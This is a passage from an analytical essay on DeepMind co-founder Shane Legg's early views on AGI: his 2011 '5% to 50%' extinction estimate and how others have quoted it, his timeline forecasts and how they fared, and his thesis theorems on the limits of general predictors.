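The plan follows closely from the 2008 comments. If the first powerful AGI is the one that matters, and nobody knows who will build it, a safety-minded funder should have a stake in as many of the likely builders as possible. Waiting for a real design also addresses Legg's worry that people who work on safety in the abstract will miss important things. He gave a similar "chicken and egg" answer in the 2011 interview.

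Others had related ideas. Goertzel, commenting under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, doubted that theory alone would produce a big breakthrough, but thought that people who had studied the theory deeply would be well placed to advise once a practical project succeeded. In the May 2011 call in Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky went further, saying he expected researchers to develop new tools for thinking about intelligence and AGI design before AGI arrived, and that these tools might make the Singularity Institute's early work irrelevant.

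A design may be beyond repair by the time anyone tries to make it safe, as Yudkowsky argued in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He thought a team would have to work with safety in mind from the start. He knew of no technique for getting a Friendly AI from a powerful system made of arbitrary parts, and though he allowed that one might exist, he was not counting on it. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser offered an imperfect comparison with autopilot software, which engineers have to build for safety from the beginning.

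Legg's background research might have reduced this problem if its results had shaped the teams' designs early on. But his plan also depended on someone recognising "serious progress" in time to act. The parent organisation would have plenty of time to change course if a promising result took ten years to lead to a dangerous machine, but if it took weeks, as some people feared, the safety work would begin when it was nearly too late.

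Funding several teams might also speed up the race that Legg wanted to make safer. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* used the example of the AI start-up Vicarious, which had raised $15 million from Good Ventures and Founders Fund. If that investment led to another $450 million for similar projects over ten years, and a third of the money went to basic AGI research, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work with no strong incentive for safety. A parent organisation could require its own teams to be careful, but not the investors and rivals who noticed that those teams were doing well.

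### Founding DeepMind

DeepMind, which Legg helped start in November 2010, looked more like one of the horses than like the parent organisation, because it was a single firm with its own research programme. Legg had described much of the technical side of that programme in December 2009, while working under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan at the Gatsby Unit. He wrote that the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Each discovery about how the brain learned narrowed the range of designs worth trying. He wanted to combine reinforcement learning with deep networks, and DeepMind's first famous system, which learned to play Atari video games in 2013, combined the two.

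Hassabis had also come to AGI through neuroscience. He has since said in interviews that a company could raise money and recruit people much faster than a university group. Legg wrote in a comment under his December post that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided mentioning AGI in their papers, for fear that other academics would label them cranks.

DeepMind's first large investor was Peter Thiel, through his firm Founders Fund. Thiel had made his fortune at PayPal and was one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Hassabis has often said that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess instead of asking for money, and that Thiel then agreed to hear the pitch. Yudkowsky had argued against their strategy two years before, but by several later accounts he made the introduction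 to Thiel. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited him in 2023 with having helped DeepMind get funded.

DeepMind's later backers, before Google bought it in 2014, included the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who also advised the company. Musk told *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI's progress, not to make money. His reasoning was a more modest version of Legg's, since an investor in a leading team can at least see what it is doing but may not be able to slow it down.

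Some people who wanted to build AGI saw no need for such precautions. Goertzel (2010), an adviser to the Singularity Institute, rejected its claim that building AGI would probably end humanity in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on 29 October 2010, a few weeks before DeepMind's founding. Legg, by contrast, took the danger seriously but went ahead anyway. His argument supported doing the work he most wanted to do. That does not make it wrong, and he had made it in 2008, when he was a finance postdoc with no AGI company to defend. But after 2010 he had a financial and professional interest in its being right, so Shulman's warning about bias applied to him more than before.

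DeepMind said very little in public during its first years. Legg had warned publicly about AI in 2008 and 2009, but under his own name and before the company existed. The evidence that safety was part of the company's plan from the beginning comes mainly from the founders' later accounts. Suleyman, for example, has recalled that the original business plan described the aim as building AGI safely and ethically. This fits well with what Legg was writing at the time, but it does not show how much money or staff the founders meant to devote to safety, or what result would have made them stop.

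## The 2011 answer on human extinction: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

DeepMind was about seven months old when Legg estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Alexander Kruel (XiXiDu) had emailed him eight questions about AI risk, and posted the replies on LessWrong on 17 June 2011. Kruel was writing to a series of experts to find out how seriously academics took such risks and to make more of them aware of the subject. In his standard invitation, he said that he was not a journalist and wanted an informal interview for a community blog. Legg's replies were informal and no longer than about ten sentences each, and in two of them he wrote that he, or people in general, didn't know.

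Kruel introduced Legg as a computer scientist who had worked with Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and mentioned the thesis and the Singularity Institute's prize. He did not mention DeepMind, although Legg's summary of his talk *From academia to industry* confirms that Legg had left academia to co-found it in 2010. Readers would have taken Legg for an academic theorist, unaware that he was already trying to build such machines. The omission matters little for the extinction figure, which did not make his company look good, but more for his answer about whether safety theory should come before AGI.

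### What Kruel asked

The figure comes from Legg's answer to the second question. Kruel asked it in words and then restated it in the notation of conditional probability:

P(negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

P(extremely negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

In a note underneath, Kruel defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. The order makes sense to anyone who thinks lasting torment would be worse than death, though it looks odd. Without the note, a reader could easily take "negative consequences" to mean lost jobs or industrial accidents. Legg did have the note. Kruel told a LessWrong reader who found the layout confusing that he had sent Legg both the plain question and the technical restatement.

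Kruel didn't define "badly done", which could mean at least three things. It could mean careless engineering, such as skipping tests. It could mean any AI whose builders had not proved it safe, which would fit Kruel's fourth question, about making AI "provably friendly". Or it could mean AI that turns out badly, in which case bad consequences would follow almost by definition. Legg's wide range suggests that he didn't take it in that last sense, but he didn't say what he took it to mean.

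### Two claims about extinction

Legg began by saying that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He then made two claims about extinction, covering vastly different periods.

Legg thought that human extinction "will probably occur" over the very long run, something like a million years, and that technology would likely play a part. This is a mild claim, because a typical mammal species lasts roughly that long anyway. It also covers any technology, so extinction through nuclear war or an engineered disease would count as well as extinction through AI.

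The range of 5% to 50% applies only to extinction within about a year of "something like human level AI". Legg introduced it with "I don't know" and then added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

He gave no figure for periods in between, such as the first ten or hundred years after human-level AI. Extinction within ten years includes extinction within one, so his probability for the decade could not have been lower than his probability for the year, and it could have been much higher. Legg's range would not include extinction caused by a machine that took three years to become capable of killing everyone, although most people would count that as a disaster caused by AI.

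### With and without "badly done"

Legg was estimating the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. It is unclear whether he kept Kruel's condition that the AI had been built badly, or meant any human-level AI, however well or badly built.

The overall risk is an average of the risk from badly done AI and the risk from well done AI, weighted by how likely each is:

P(extinction) = P(badly done) × P(extinction | badly done) + P(well done) × P(extinction | well done)

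Suppose that half of AI projects are badly done, that the others carry no risk at all, and that any project is equally likely to be the one that reaches human level. If 5–50% is the risk from badly done AI, the overall risk is only half as large:

Low end: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0% = 2.5%

High end: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25%

Other assumptions give quite different results. None of the figures in the first two columns below comes from Legg.

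| Chance that the AI is badly done | Risk if it is well done | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.5–5% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.5–25% |
| 50% | 2% | 3.5–26% |
| 90% | 0% | 4.5–45% |

The overall risk also depends on how many teams build human-level AI. If three teams reached it in the same year, and each had an independent 50% chance of doing it badly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The overall risk would then be about 4.4–44%, even if a second or third bad machine added no danger. With enough teams, at least one is almost certain to do it badly, so that condition hardly changes the estimate.

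The wording partly supports both readings. People who answer a conditional question usually accept the condition without repeating it, and Legg had it in front of him twice. But he started by questioning the terms and replacing them with his own, then wrote about human-level AI without mentioning how well anyone had built it. His remark about the next million years also ignored the condition. It seems slightly more likely that he kept the condition when he gave the range, though the text doesn't settle the matter.

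Legg may have thought the overall risk was close to the conditional one. In 2009 he had predicted that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s, when he expected many groups to be working on AGI. If "badly done" meant "without a proof of safety", he would therefore have expected nearly all AI to be badly done. If it meant carelessness, the two risks could have differed much more.

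On either reading, the estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives. To get Legg's probability of extinction from AI by a given date, one would also have to multiply by his probability that such AI exists by then, and choose how long after its arrival an extinction would still count.

### What such a wide range conveys

If the probability of extinction is 5%, survival is nineteen times as likely as extinction, while at 50% the two are equally likely. Most people would behave very differently depending on which they believed. Someone with a serious illness might well accept an operation that had a 5% chance of killing them, but they would accept a 50% chance only if they were already close to death.

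It is tempting to replace the range with a number in the middle, but there are several middles:

- The ordinary average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%.
- The geometric mean, which is the same multiple of 5% as 50% is of it, is about 15.8%.
- The midpoint on a scale of odds is about 18.7%.

Legg gave no reason to prefer any of these, and he did not say how much weight he put on each end. If he had given 5% a weight of 0.9 and 50% a weight of 0.1, his overall probability would have been 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. With the weights reversed, it would have been 45.5%.

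Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" reads more like two examples of numbers that would not have surprised him than like a confidence interval, in which a forecaster states how sure they are that the true value lies between two limits. He might have accepted 2% or 60% if pressed. He did convey that he would not call the danger negligible or nearly certain.

In his first question, Kruel asked for the years by which human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and Legg gave three dates without comment. He had been thinking about those dates for years. By contrast, he hedged both before and after giving his extinction figure, so it makes sense to treat it as much less considered than the dates.

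### Suffering, and the ranking of risks

Legg was more confident about the other half of the second question. If Kruel meant prolonged suffering, Legg thought it "quite unlikely". He expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently", and he did not think anyone would deliberately design such machines to maximise suffering.

These reasons cover only a machine that tries to get rid of people and builders who want people to suffer. Legg did not discuss a government that uses a powerful machine to oppress its population for a very long time, or a machine that keeps people alive in bad conditions for some purpose of its own, though he may have thought those cases unlikely as well.

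The answer differs slightly from Legg's 2008 thesis, in which he wrote that power amplifies intention without making clear whose intention. In 2011 he imagined the machine itself deciding to remove humanity. He presented this as a hypothetical and still did not explain why a machine would decide to do it.

In his sixth question, Kruel asked which existential risk was most likely to do the greatest damage to Legg's own long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted that he knew little about pathogens. This ranking doesn't show how large he thought either risk was. AI could have come first with a probability of 1% if he thought every other risk was less likely.

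### The chicken and the egg

Kruel's fourth question was whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, and asked how they could make something safe when they didn't properly understand it. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in the meantime, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a "concrete and grounded understanding of AGI".

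He had taken the same position against Yudkowsky in 2008, though less politely. It was also a concession, because he and Hutter had published a formal definition of intelligence and a way to measure it, and he evidently did not think that the field had accepted either.

One LessWrong commenter replied that understanding AGI is different from trying to build one, and that researchers could study a range of possible designs, check that every design in it was safe, and only then explore the range by building. This is a fair objection, since Legg had moved rather quickly from needing to understand AGI to needing an actual design. But the plan required a range that researchers could describe exactly and that also contained something buildable, and in 2011 nobody had one. AIXI was exact but could not be built, while the brain-inspired systems that Legg favoured could run on real computers, but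 nobody could describe their behaviour well enough to prove much about it.

The missing mention of DeepMind does matter here. The question was in effect whether people like Legg should hold off, and he gave a reason not to. Readers could judge that reason on its merits, but Kruel's introduction gave no hint that Legg had a company depending on it.

### Money, culture and an arms race

When Kruel asked how much more money the world needed to spend on reducing the risks from AI, Legg chose "much more" from the options offered. But he added that simply spending more was unlikely to help much and could even make things worse. He thought the biggest obstacle was cultural, because serious study of the risks would remain fringe as long as people did not expect to see human-level AI in their lifetimes. He expected this to change as the technology progressed.

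This agrees with his thesis, which had called the subject "almost taboo". A large grant does little good if the researchers who could use it fear that colleagues will laugh at them. Legg did not explain how money could make matters worse. Perhaps he thought that badly chosen projects would discredit the subject, or that some of the money would speed up AGI.

Legg told Kruel that awareness of the risks was too low, but that raising it could be a "double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic". That could set off some kind of arms race, which he thought would likely be bad.

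A warning that a machine could come close to absolute power could also make people want to build it. An official who believes the warning may conclude that the project should stop, or that his own side should finish first. He is more likely to try to finish first if he suspects that others are already trying. Secrecy makes this worse, because each side has to guess how far the others have got and has reason to guess high.

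Legg wanted more people to take the danger seriously, but he feared that some of them would respond by racing to build the technology. He did not tell Kruel how to raise awareness without encouraging that race. One possibility is to start early, among researchers, while the technology still seems too distant to fight over. That fits his thesis, in which he had urged people to think the issues through before intelligent machines were clearly on the way, but he did not make the connection in the interview.

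### Would a machine keep some people alive?

Commenters on LessWrong argued more about extinction itself than about Legg's range. One liked the answers but thought extinction unlikely unless people made very serious mistakes or aliens wiped them out. He argued that most intelligent agents would see some value in history, and that no sane agent would throw away the evidence of the major evolutionary transition humans had set off. He concluded that even a machine with no affection for people would keep some of them, or at least the information needed to recreate them.

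Another commenter asked whether this was extinction under a different name, since most people would say humans were extinct if a machine held complete records of humanity but rarely or never ran them. The first commenter accepted that he was talking partly about what he called "information-theoretic" extinction, the loss of all information about humans, but he also expected some actual humans to survive. He thought future civilisations might repeatedly study or simulate this period, because humans would be useful evidence about what aliens could be like. Even so, he thought humans would inevitably dwindle to a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem.

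The commenter's argument has two problems. First, in Legg's framework an extremely intelligent agent can have almost any goal, so it would not necessarily care about history for its own sake. Second, the commenter also argued, roughly, that history would be useful for other goals, but that is a reason to keep information, and a machine might need fewer resources to store genomes, books and brain scans than to feed several thousand people.

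If the commenter was right, the chance of literal extinction is lower than Legg's range suggests, but the chance of a catastrophe may be the same. A few people kept in the equivalent of a museum would preserve the species, but humanity would still have permanently lost control of its future.

At the end of the exchange, the first commenter said he believed LessWrong had a party line that an indifferent superintelligence would recycle people for their atoms. He suggested that the Singularity Institute had a financial reason not to question this view, since donors give more readily to save the world than to save most of it. The other commenter replied that the institute's few research fellows held varied opinions, and warned against guessing what they wanted.

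### How others have quoted the answer

After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a LessWrong user asked Legg for another interview. One of his prepared questions was whether Legg's opinion of the risks had changed since 2011. Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media. Reporters who wanted his views on the danger had to rely on the 2011 interview.

In the Huffington Post article *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, Bosker (2014) introduced Legg's answer as an "ominous prediction" more suited to "a ranting survivalist" than to a prize-winning computer scientist. She then quoted his claim that human extinction will probably occur eventually, and the phrase "number 1 risk for this century". She did not mention the million years at this point, or his range of 5% to 50%. A claim about technology in general and the very distant future therefore appeared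 next to the news that Google had bought an AI company. This made the prediction sound more certain than anything Legg had said about AI, and readers missed the most alarming number he gave, the 50%.

The New Zealand site NZEdge repeated the passage almost word for word. Its headline, *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, turned Legg's personal ranking into a flat statement and left out that he was ranking risks for this century.

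In December, Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power Of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) went further, saying that Legg thought his team's own advances could be "what finishes off the human race". It cited the same two quotations as evidence. Legg had not said this to Kruel, and neither the quotations nor the rest of the interview mentions DeepMind. He may well have believed it, since he had written in 2008 that the first powerful AGI might kill people and had since set out to build one.

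The best-known misattribution is a milder one. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a widely read 2016 introduction by the blogger Scott Alexander, credits two phrases about superintelligence to Legg's interviews: "the number one risk for this century" and "something approaching absolute power". The first is close to what Legg told Kruel, but with "my" changed to "the". The second comes from the end of Legg's thesis, in a sentence that began with "if". Dropping the "if" makes the remark sound like a forecast. Alexander knew the source, because a year earlier he had quoted the line in full in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* and credited it to the dissertation. The most likely explanation is that he was combining two sources in one sentence.

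Other writers have cited the interview for Legg's predictions of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. In a 2023 profile, TIME cited his estimate of a 50% chance by 2028.

The range has spread mainly through lists of people's "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely put the odds at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

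Legg's range is hard to compare with the other estimates in these lists. A p(doom) often has no time limit and may include disasters that leave survivors, and this difference would make his figure too low. If his estimate assumed that the AI was "badly done", that alone would make it too high, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. One popular online table gives his p(doom) as about 5–50% and dates it 23 May 2025, the day somebody looked up the interview. Readers who trust that date will think Legg repeated the estimate fourteen years later, as a senior figure at Google DeepMind.

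The fullest of these quotations is by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They include Kruel's question with "badly done AI" and both definitions, the one-year limit, Legg's doubt that anybody had a good estimate, and most of his answer on suffering. They leave out his opening caution about definitions and his claim about eventual extinction. These omissions make the answer tidier but do not change what the range refers to.

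In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single p(doom). They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society, because someone who thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe may give the same number as someone who thinks people could prevent it but won't. Kruel's "badly done" was a rough condition of this kind, but he never asked for the probability if AI was done well. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field of AI immediately. Legg gave 5% as his lower figure while running a company that was trying to build AGI.

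## The forecasts of timing and speed that the estimate depends on

Legg's range of 5% to 50% covers only the year or so after human-level AI arrives. To calculate a chance of extinction by a particular date, one also needs his forecast of when that will happen. The estimate also depends on how quickly he thought such AI could become superhuman, since a machine that stayed at the level of a competent person for several years would be unlikely to kill everyone in the first year.

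### When Legg expected human-level AI

In the 2011 interview, Kruel first asked Legg for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. In a technical restatement of the question, he specified no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050 without further comment.

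Six months later, on 31 December, Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. His forecast was a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. The mode is the most likely date. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probability, and it is later because a log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates. He had first separated the two in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, where he found that the probability he gave to the 2030s made his average later.

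The rest of the curve follows from those two numbers and a starting date. Counting in years from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 and the mean is 16:

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 13

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13. So σ, which sets the width of the curve, is about 0.37, and μ is about 2.70. The median is e^μ, or 14.9 years.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Interview, June 2011 | Fitted curve, December 2011 |
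|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2018 | 2021 |
| 50% | 2028 | 2027 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2036 |

The fitted dates are a reconstruction, but starting the count in 2010 moves none of them by more than about half a year.

The two forecasts have similar medians but very different 10% and 90% dates, which are 32 years apart in the interview and only 15 on the fitted curve. The interview dates also roughly fit a log-normal curve, but its σ is about 0.7, nearly twice that of the fitted curve. Legg said in December that his prediction had not changed, so one of the two forecasts probably didn't express what he thought. It seems to be the interview, because in 2009 he had put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, a range about as narrow as the fitted curve's. He may just have given Kruel round numbers in the interview.

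The wider dates were still probably the better forecast. In the comments on the 2009 post, Shulman told Legg that he needed a good explanation of why other able people disagreed to be 90% confident in such a short period. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power together. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted there was quite likely a selection bias in whom he asked. He gave little weight to cognitive science, which struck him as closer to philosophy.

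That explains how he came to his view but hardly justifies such confidence. In the same post he called the workings of the brain's cortex the "really tough nut to crack" and said it was hard to tell how much real progress anyone was making on it. He was relying on machine learning to supply a substitute, and if it hadn't, human-level AI could easily have arrived long after 2036.

### Combining the dates with the extinction estimate

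Suppose for the moment that the risk is the same whenever the AI arrives. Then the chance that it arrives by a given date and that extinction follows within about a year is:

P(AI by the date) × P(extinction within a year | AI)

Legg did not do this calculation. The results below use his dates and his range, with the fitted curve for comparison.

| AI arrives by | Chance, interview | Extinction risk | Chance, fitted curve | Extinction risk |
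|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 0.5–5% | 0.7% | 0.04–0.4% |
| 2028 | 50% | 2.5–25% | 57% | 2.9–29% |
| 2050 | 90% | 4.5–45% | 99% | 5–50% |

The choice of forecast makes a large difference for 2018 and little difference for later years. All the figures assume that no catastrophe stops AI research first. A one-in-ten chance of such a catastrophe would lower each figure by a tenth. The figures would also be lower if Legg meant his range to apply only to badly done AI.

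The risk probably depends on when the machine arrives. An early arrival would leave less time for work on safety, and in the talk that Wood reported, Legg expected no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s. An arrival in 2050 would give researchers about three more decades to find one, but far more computing power would also be available. In his 2009 post, Legg expected the fastest computers to reach 10^20 calculations a second before 2030, a hundred times his forecast for 2020. The more spare capacity there is when somebody finds the right algorithm, the further they can scale it up immediately. More companies and governments might also be competing by 2050, in the arms race he worried about in the interview.

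To see how much this matters, take a risk of 30% and the interview's dates, which give a 10% chance of arrival before 2018, 40% from 2018 to 2028, and 40% from 2028 to 2050. Then let the risk fall or rise over the three periods:

Constant at 30%: 0.9 × 30% = 27%

Falling from 50% to 30% to 10%: (0.1 × 50%) + (0.4 × 30%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 21%

Rising from 10% to 30% to 50%: (0.1 × 10%) + (0.4 × 30%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 33%

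Even these large changes in risk alter the total by less than a quarter. Legg's uncertainty about the risk itself matters much more, because the top of his range is ten times the bottom.

### How fast a human-level machine might improve

Kruel's third question asked how likely a human-level AGI was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days, or five years. He specified a machine running at human speed with a 100-gigabit internet connection. Legg gave no probabilities and said a lot depended on what the machine was good at.

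He suspected that the team who understood the system would first scale it up to something significantly superhuman. He thought the machine would probably then start to improve itself. His thesis had said that a much more powerful machine would follow the first success "for sure", and the interview makes it clearer who he thought would build it. It also makes the danger look a little more manageable, because people doing the scaling can stop to test the machine before they make it superhuman, although a team that fears its rivals may not want to.

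Legg said that what would happen next "could be very fast, could be impossible". Even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power. He had left this possibility out when he discussed the intelligence explosion in his thesis.

The difference matters a great deal for an estimate that covers only one year. Suppose that a machine's first improvement to itself takes six months. If each further improvement takes half as long as the last, the whole series takes no more than a year, however many steps there are:

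6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Physical limits would eventually stop the series, but the machine could be vastly more capable by then. If each improvement takes twice as long as the last, the machine finishes only one in its first year, the second after 18 months and the third after three and a half years. If people also have to build a new data centre to scale up the original system, most of the year could pass before self-improvement begins. Someone who expected slow improvement could therefore accept that AI might eventually kill everyone and still choose a number near the bottom of Legg's range, or below it.

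### What the thesis proved about powerful algorithms

In Chapter 5 of the thesis, Legg examined a different kind of limit, on how general a predictor can be. He treated prediction as central to the problem because an agent that learns from rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. He had published the core results in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* in 2006. He credited a colleague, Alexey Chernov, with encouraging him to expand a few short proofs into a full paper, and called this a turning point in his thesis.

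The chapter is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when that will be. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is again the length, in bits, of its shortest program.

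No predictor can learn every sequence, because for any predictor one can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor that starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat is wrong about every bit of the simple sequence 101010…. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the conflict underlying this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who raised it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction.

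Legg then looked at the length of the program that generates the contrary sequence. It needs a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing the guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats. It follows that a predictor p which can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of nearly n or more:

K(p) ≥ n − c

Here c is a constant that does not depend on n. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a random million-bit string that repeats forever. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

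The other main theorem is that, beyond some value of n, a consistent formal system cannot prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though such programs exist. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, then print the predictor that the proof was about. This search program needs only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes roughly log n bits to write down. The predictor would therefore have a complexity of only about log n plus a constant. For large n that is much less than n, which contradicts the earlier result.

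Legg thought that for reasonable choices of formal system and reference computer, the limit would begin to apply at an n of around 1,000. A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, so fairly short programs can generate these sequences.

Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Later AI research did go that way, as researchers trained large neural networks and tested them to find out what they could do. This shift is consistent with the theorems, though they didn't cause it. A trained network is extremely complex, and most of the complexity comes from its training data. The program that trains it is short, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a predictor's complexity includes everything it contains before it sees the new sequence.

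The theorem sets an extreme standard for a working predictor, which has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that take an absurdly long time to compute. A system could fail that test and still be better than people at science, business and war. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* reads too much into the theorem when it cites the thesis as proof that the algorithms "powerful enough to be of interest cannot be proven to work". The post uses this as a reason to doubt that anyone could formally prove a superintelligent system friendly, everywhere and always.

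Legg proved that the difficulty disappears if one leaves out the sequences that are hardest to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit eventually takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. It does so by running every program up to a certain length, so after seeing just 50 bits, it might need 5 × 10^30 steps to guess the next one. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would take about 160,000 years. The predictor would have to be far more efficient to be useful, and the two theorems don't cover efficiency. Legg wrote that the aim should be to efficiently predict sequences with limited computing needs. He thought somebody might find a good algorithm for this before anyone had a theory of which sequences it could handle.

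The theorems do not rule out proofs of safety either. Engineers can write a program that provably never sends a certain command, even if they cannot prove how much it can learn. Proving that a machine would be good for humanity faces a more basic obstacle, because nobody knows how to state that goal mathematically.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) addresses safety directly and uses similar methods, which parallel the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and an AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI, because it cannot solve some problems that a person can easily and provably solve. The proofs cover program verification, planning and finding paths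 through networks. But few people would call a person unsafe for making one false claim, and the paper notes that real systems may rely on more practical definitions.

Legg's reasoning suggests a limit on self-improvement. A machine working entirely alone cannot write a successor much more complex than itself, because the machine is already a program that produces the successor. His theorem implies that the successor cannot be much more general either. This limit offers little reassurance in practice, because a real machine could collect new information from the world, and its successor could be a million times faster without being any more general.

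### How the early forecasts turned out

Legg gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, and it did not arrive by then. His most likely year, 2025, has also passed. He does not seem to think it arrived then, since The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he still gives even odds that a system able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically can will exist by 2028.

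The absence of human-level AI at the end of 2025 would not be a serious failure of Legg's forecast. The curve fitted to his 2011 post gives a 43% chance of arrival by then, so a later date was slightly more likely. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, the same curve gives a 36% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028. Legg also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did. He may be right, but such denials would make his forecast harder to check.

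In the December 2011 post, Legg added a prediction that was easier to test. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one system.

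DeepMind's Gato came much closer in May 2022. It was a single neural network trained on 604 tasks, and could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. But it did not process sound and was weak at tasks unlike those in its training. By 2025, Google DeepMind was adapting its Gemini models, which handle text, images and sound, to control robots in unfamiliar situations. Legg correctly predicted the kind of system that was coming, but his date was between two and a half and about five years too early, depending on how strictly one reads his list.

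Kruel's eighth question asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI no more than five years away. Legg called the question difficult, but he thought people would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from a stream of perceptions and transfer what it understood from one game to another. According to Wood, Legg had already described a modest example in his 2009 Halloween talk. This was MC-AIXI, a scaled-down version of AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a form of Pac-Man without anyone building in good strategies for them.

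DeepMind's 2013 Atari system learned from the picture on the screen, but it had to learn each game separately. Gato played many games with one network, but it learned them by copying expert play, and this training helped little with an Atari game it had not seen. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, used a Gemini model to play three-dimensional games from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It could follow instructions in games it had never trained on and could, for example, apply what it learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. It still had trouble with long tasks and had a short memory.

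General-purpose models became much better at unfamiliar games during 2026, so AI seems to have largely reached Legg's milestone. If the milestone is dated to late 2025, the five years in Kruel's question end in late 2030.

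## How other experts answered the same question

Legg was one of dozens of people who answered Kruel's questions, and few of the others seem to have thought extinction nearly as likely as he did. Kruel ran the interviews from 2011 to 2013, according to Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020). In *Kruel AI Interviews*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, counted 37 experts and judged that most found extinction from human-level AI implausible.

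Twenty of the experts gave a full set of dates for human-level AI, and their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2035. Legg's date of 2028 was a little earlier, but he differed from the other experts much more on extinction.

### Three versions of the question

After Legg's interview, Kruel dropped the phrase "negative consequences" from the question and asked directly for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. He also defined "badly done" AI as an AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". That definition would have covered practically any self-modifying AGI, but Legg had answered without seeing it.

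In a later version, Kruel limited the question to extinction within 100 years, after Kevin Korb, a computer scientist at Monash University, pointed out that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1. Kruel defended his wording on LessWrong, saying he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. None of the versions had a one-year limit, which Legg added himself.

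Several people gave a figure for extinction as well as dates for human-level AI:

| Respondent | Chance of extinction | What the figure refers to | 10% / 50% / 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|
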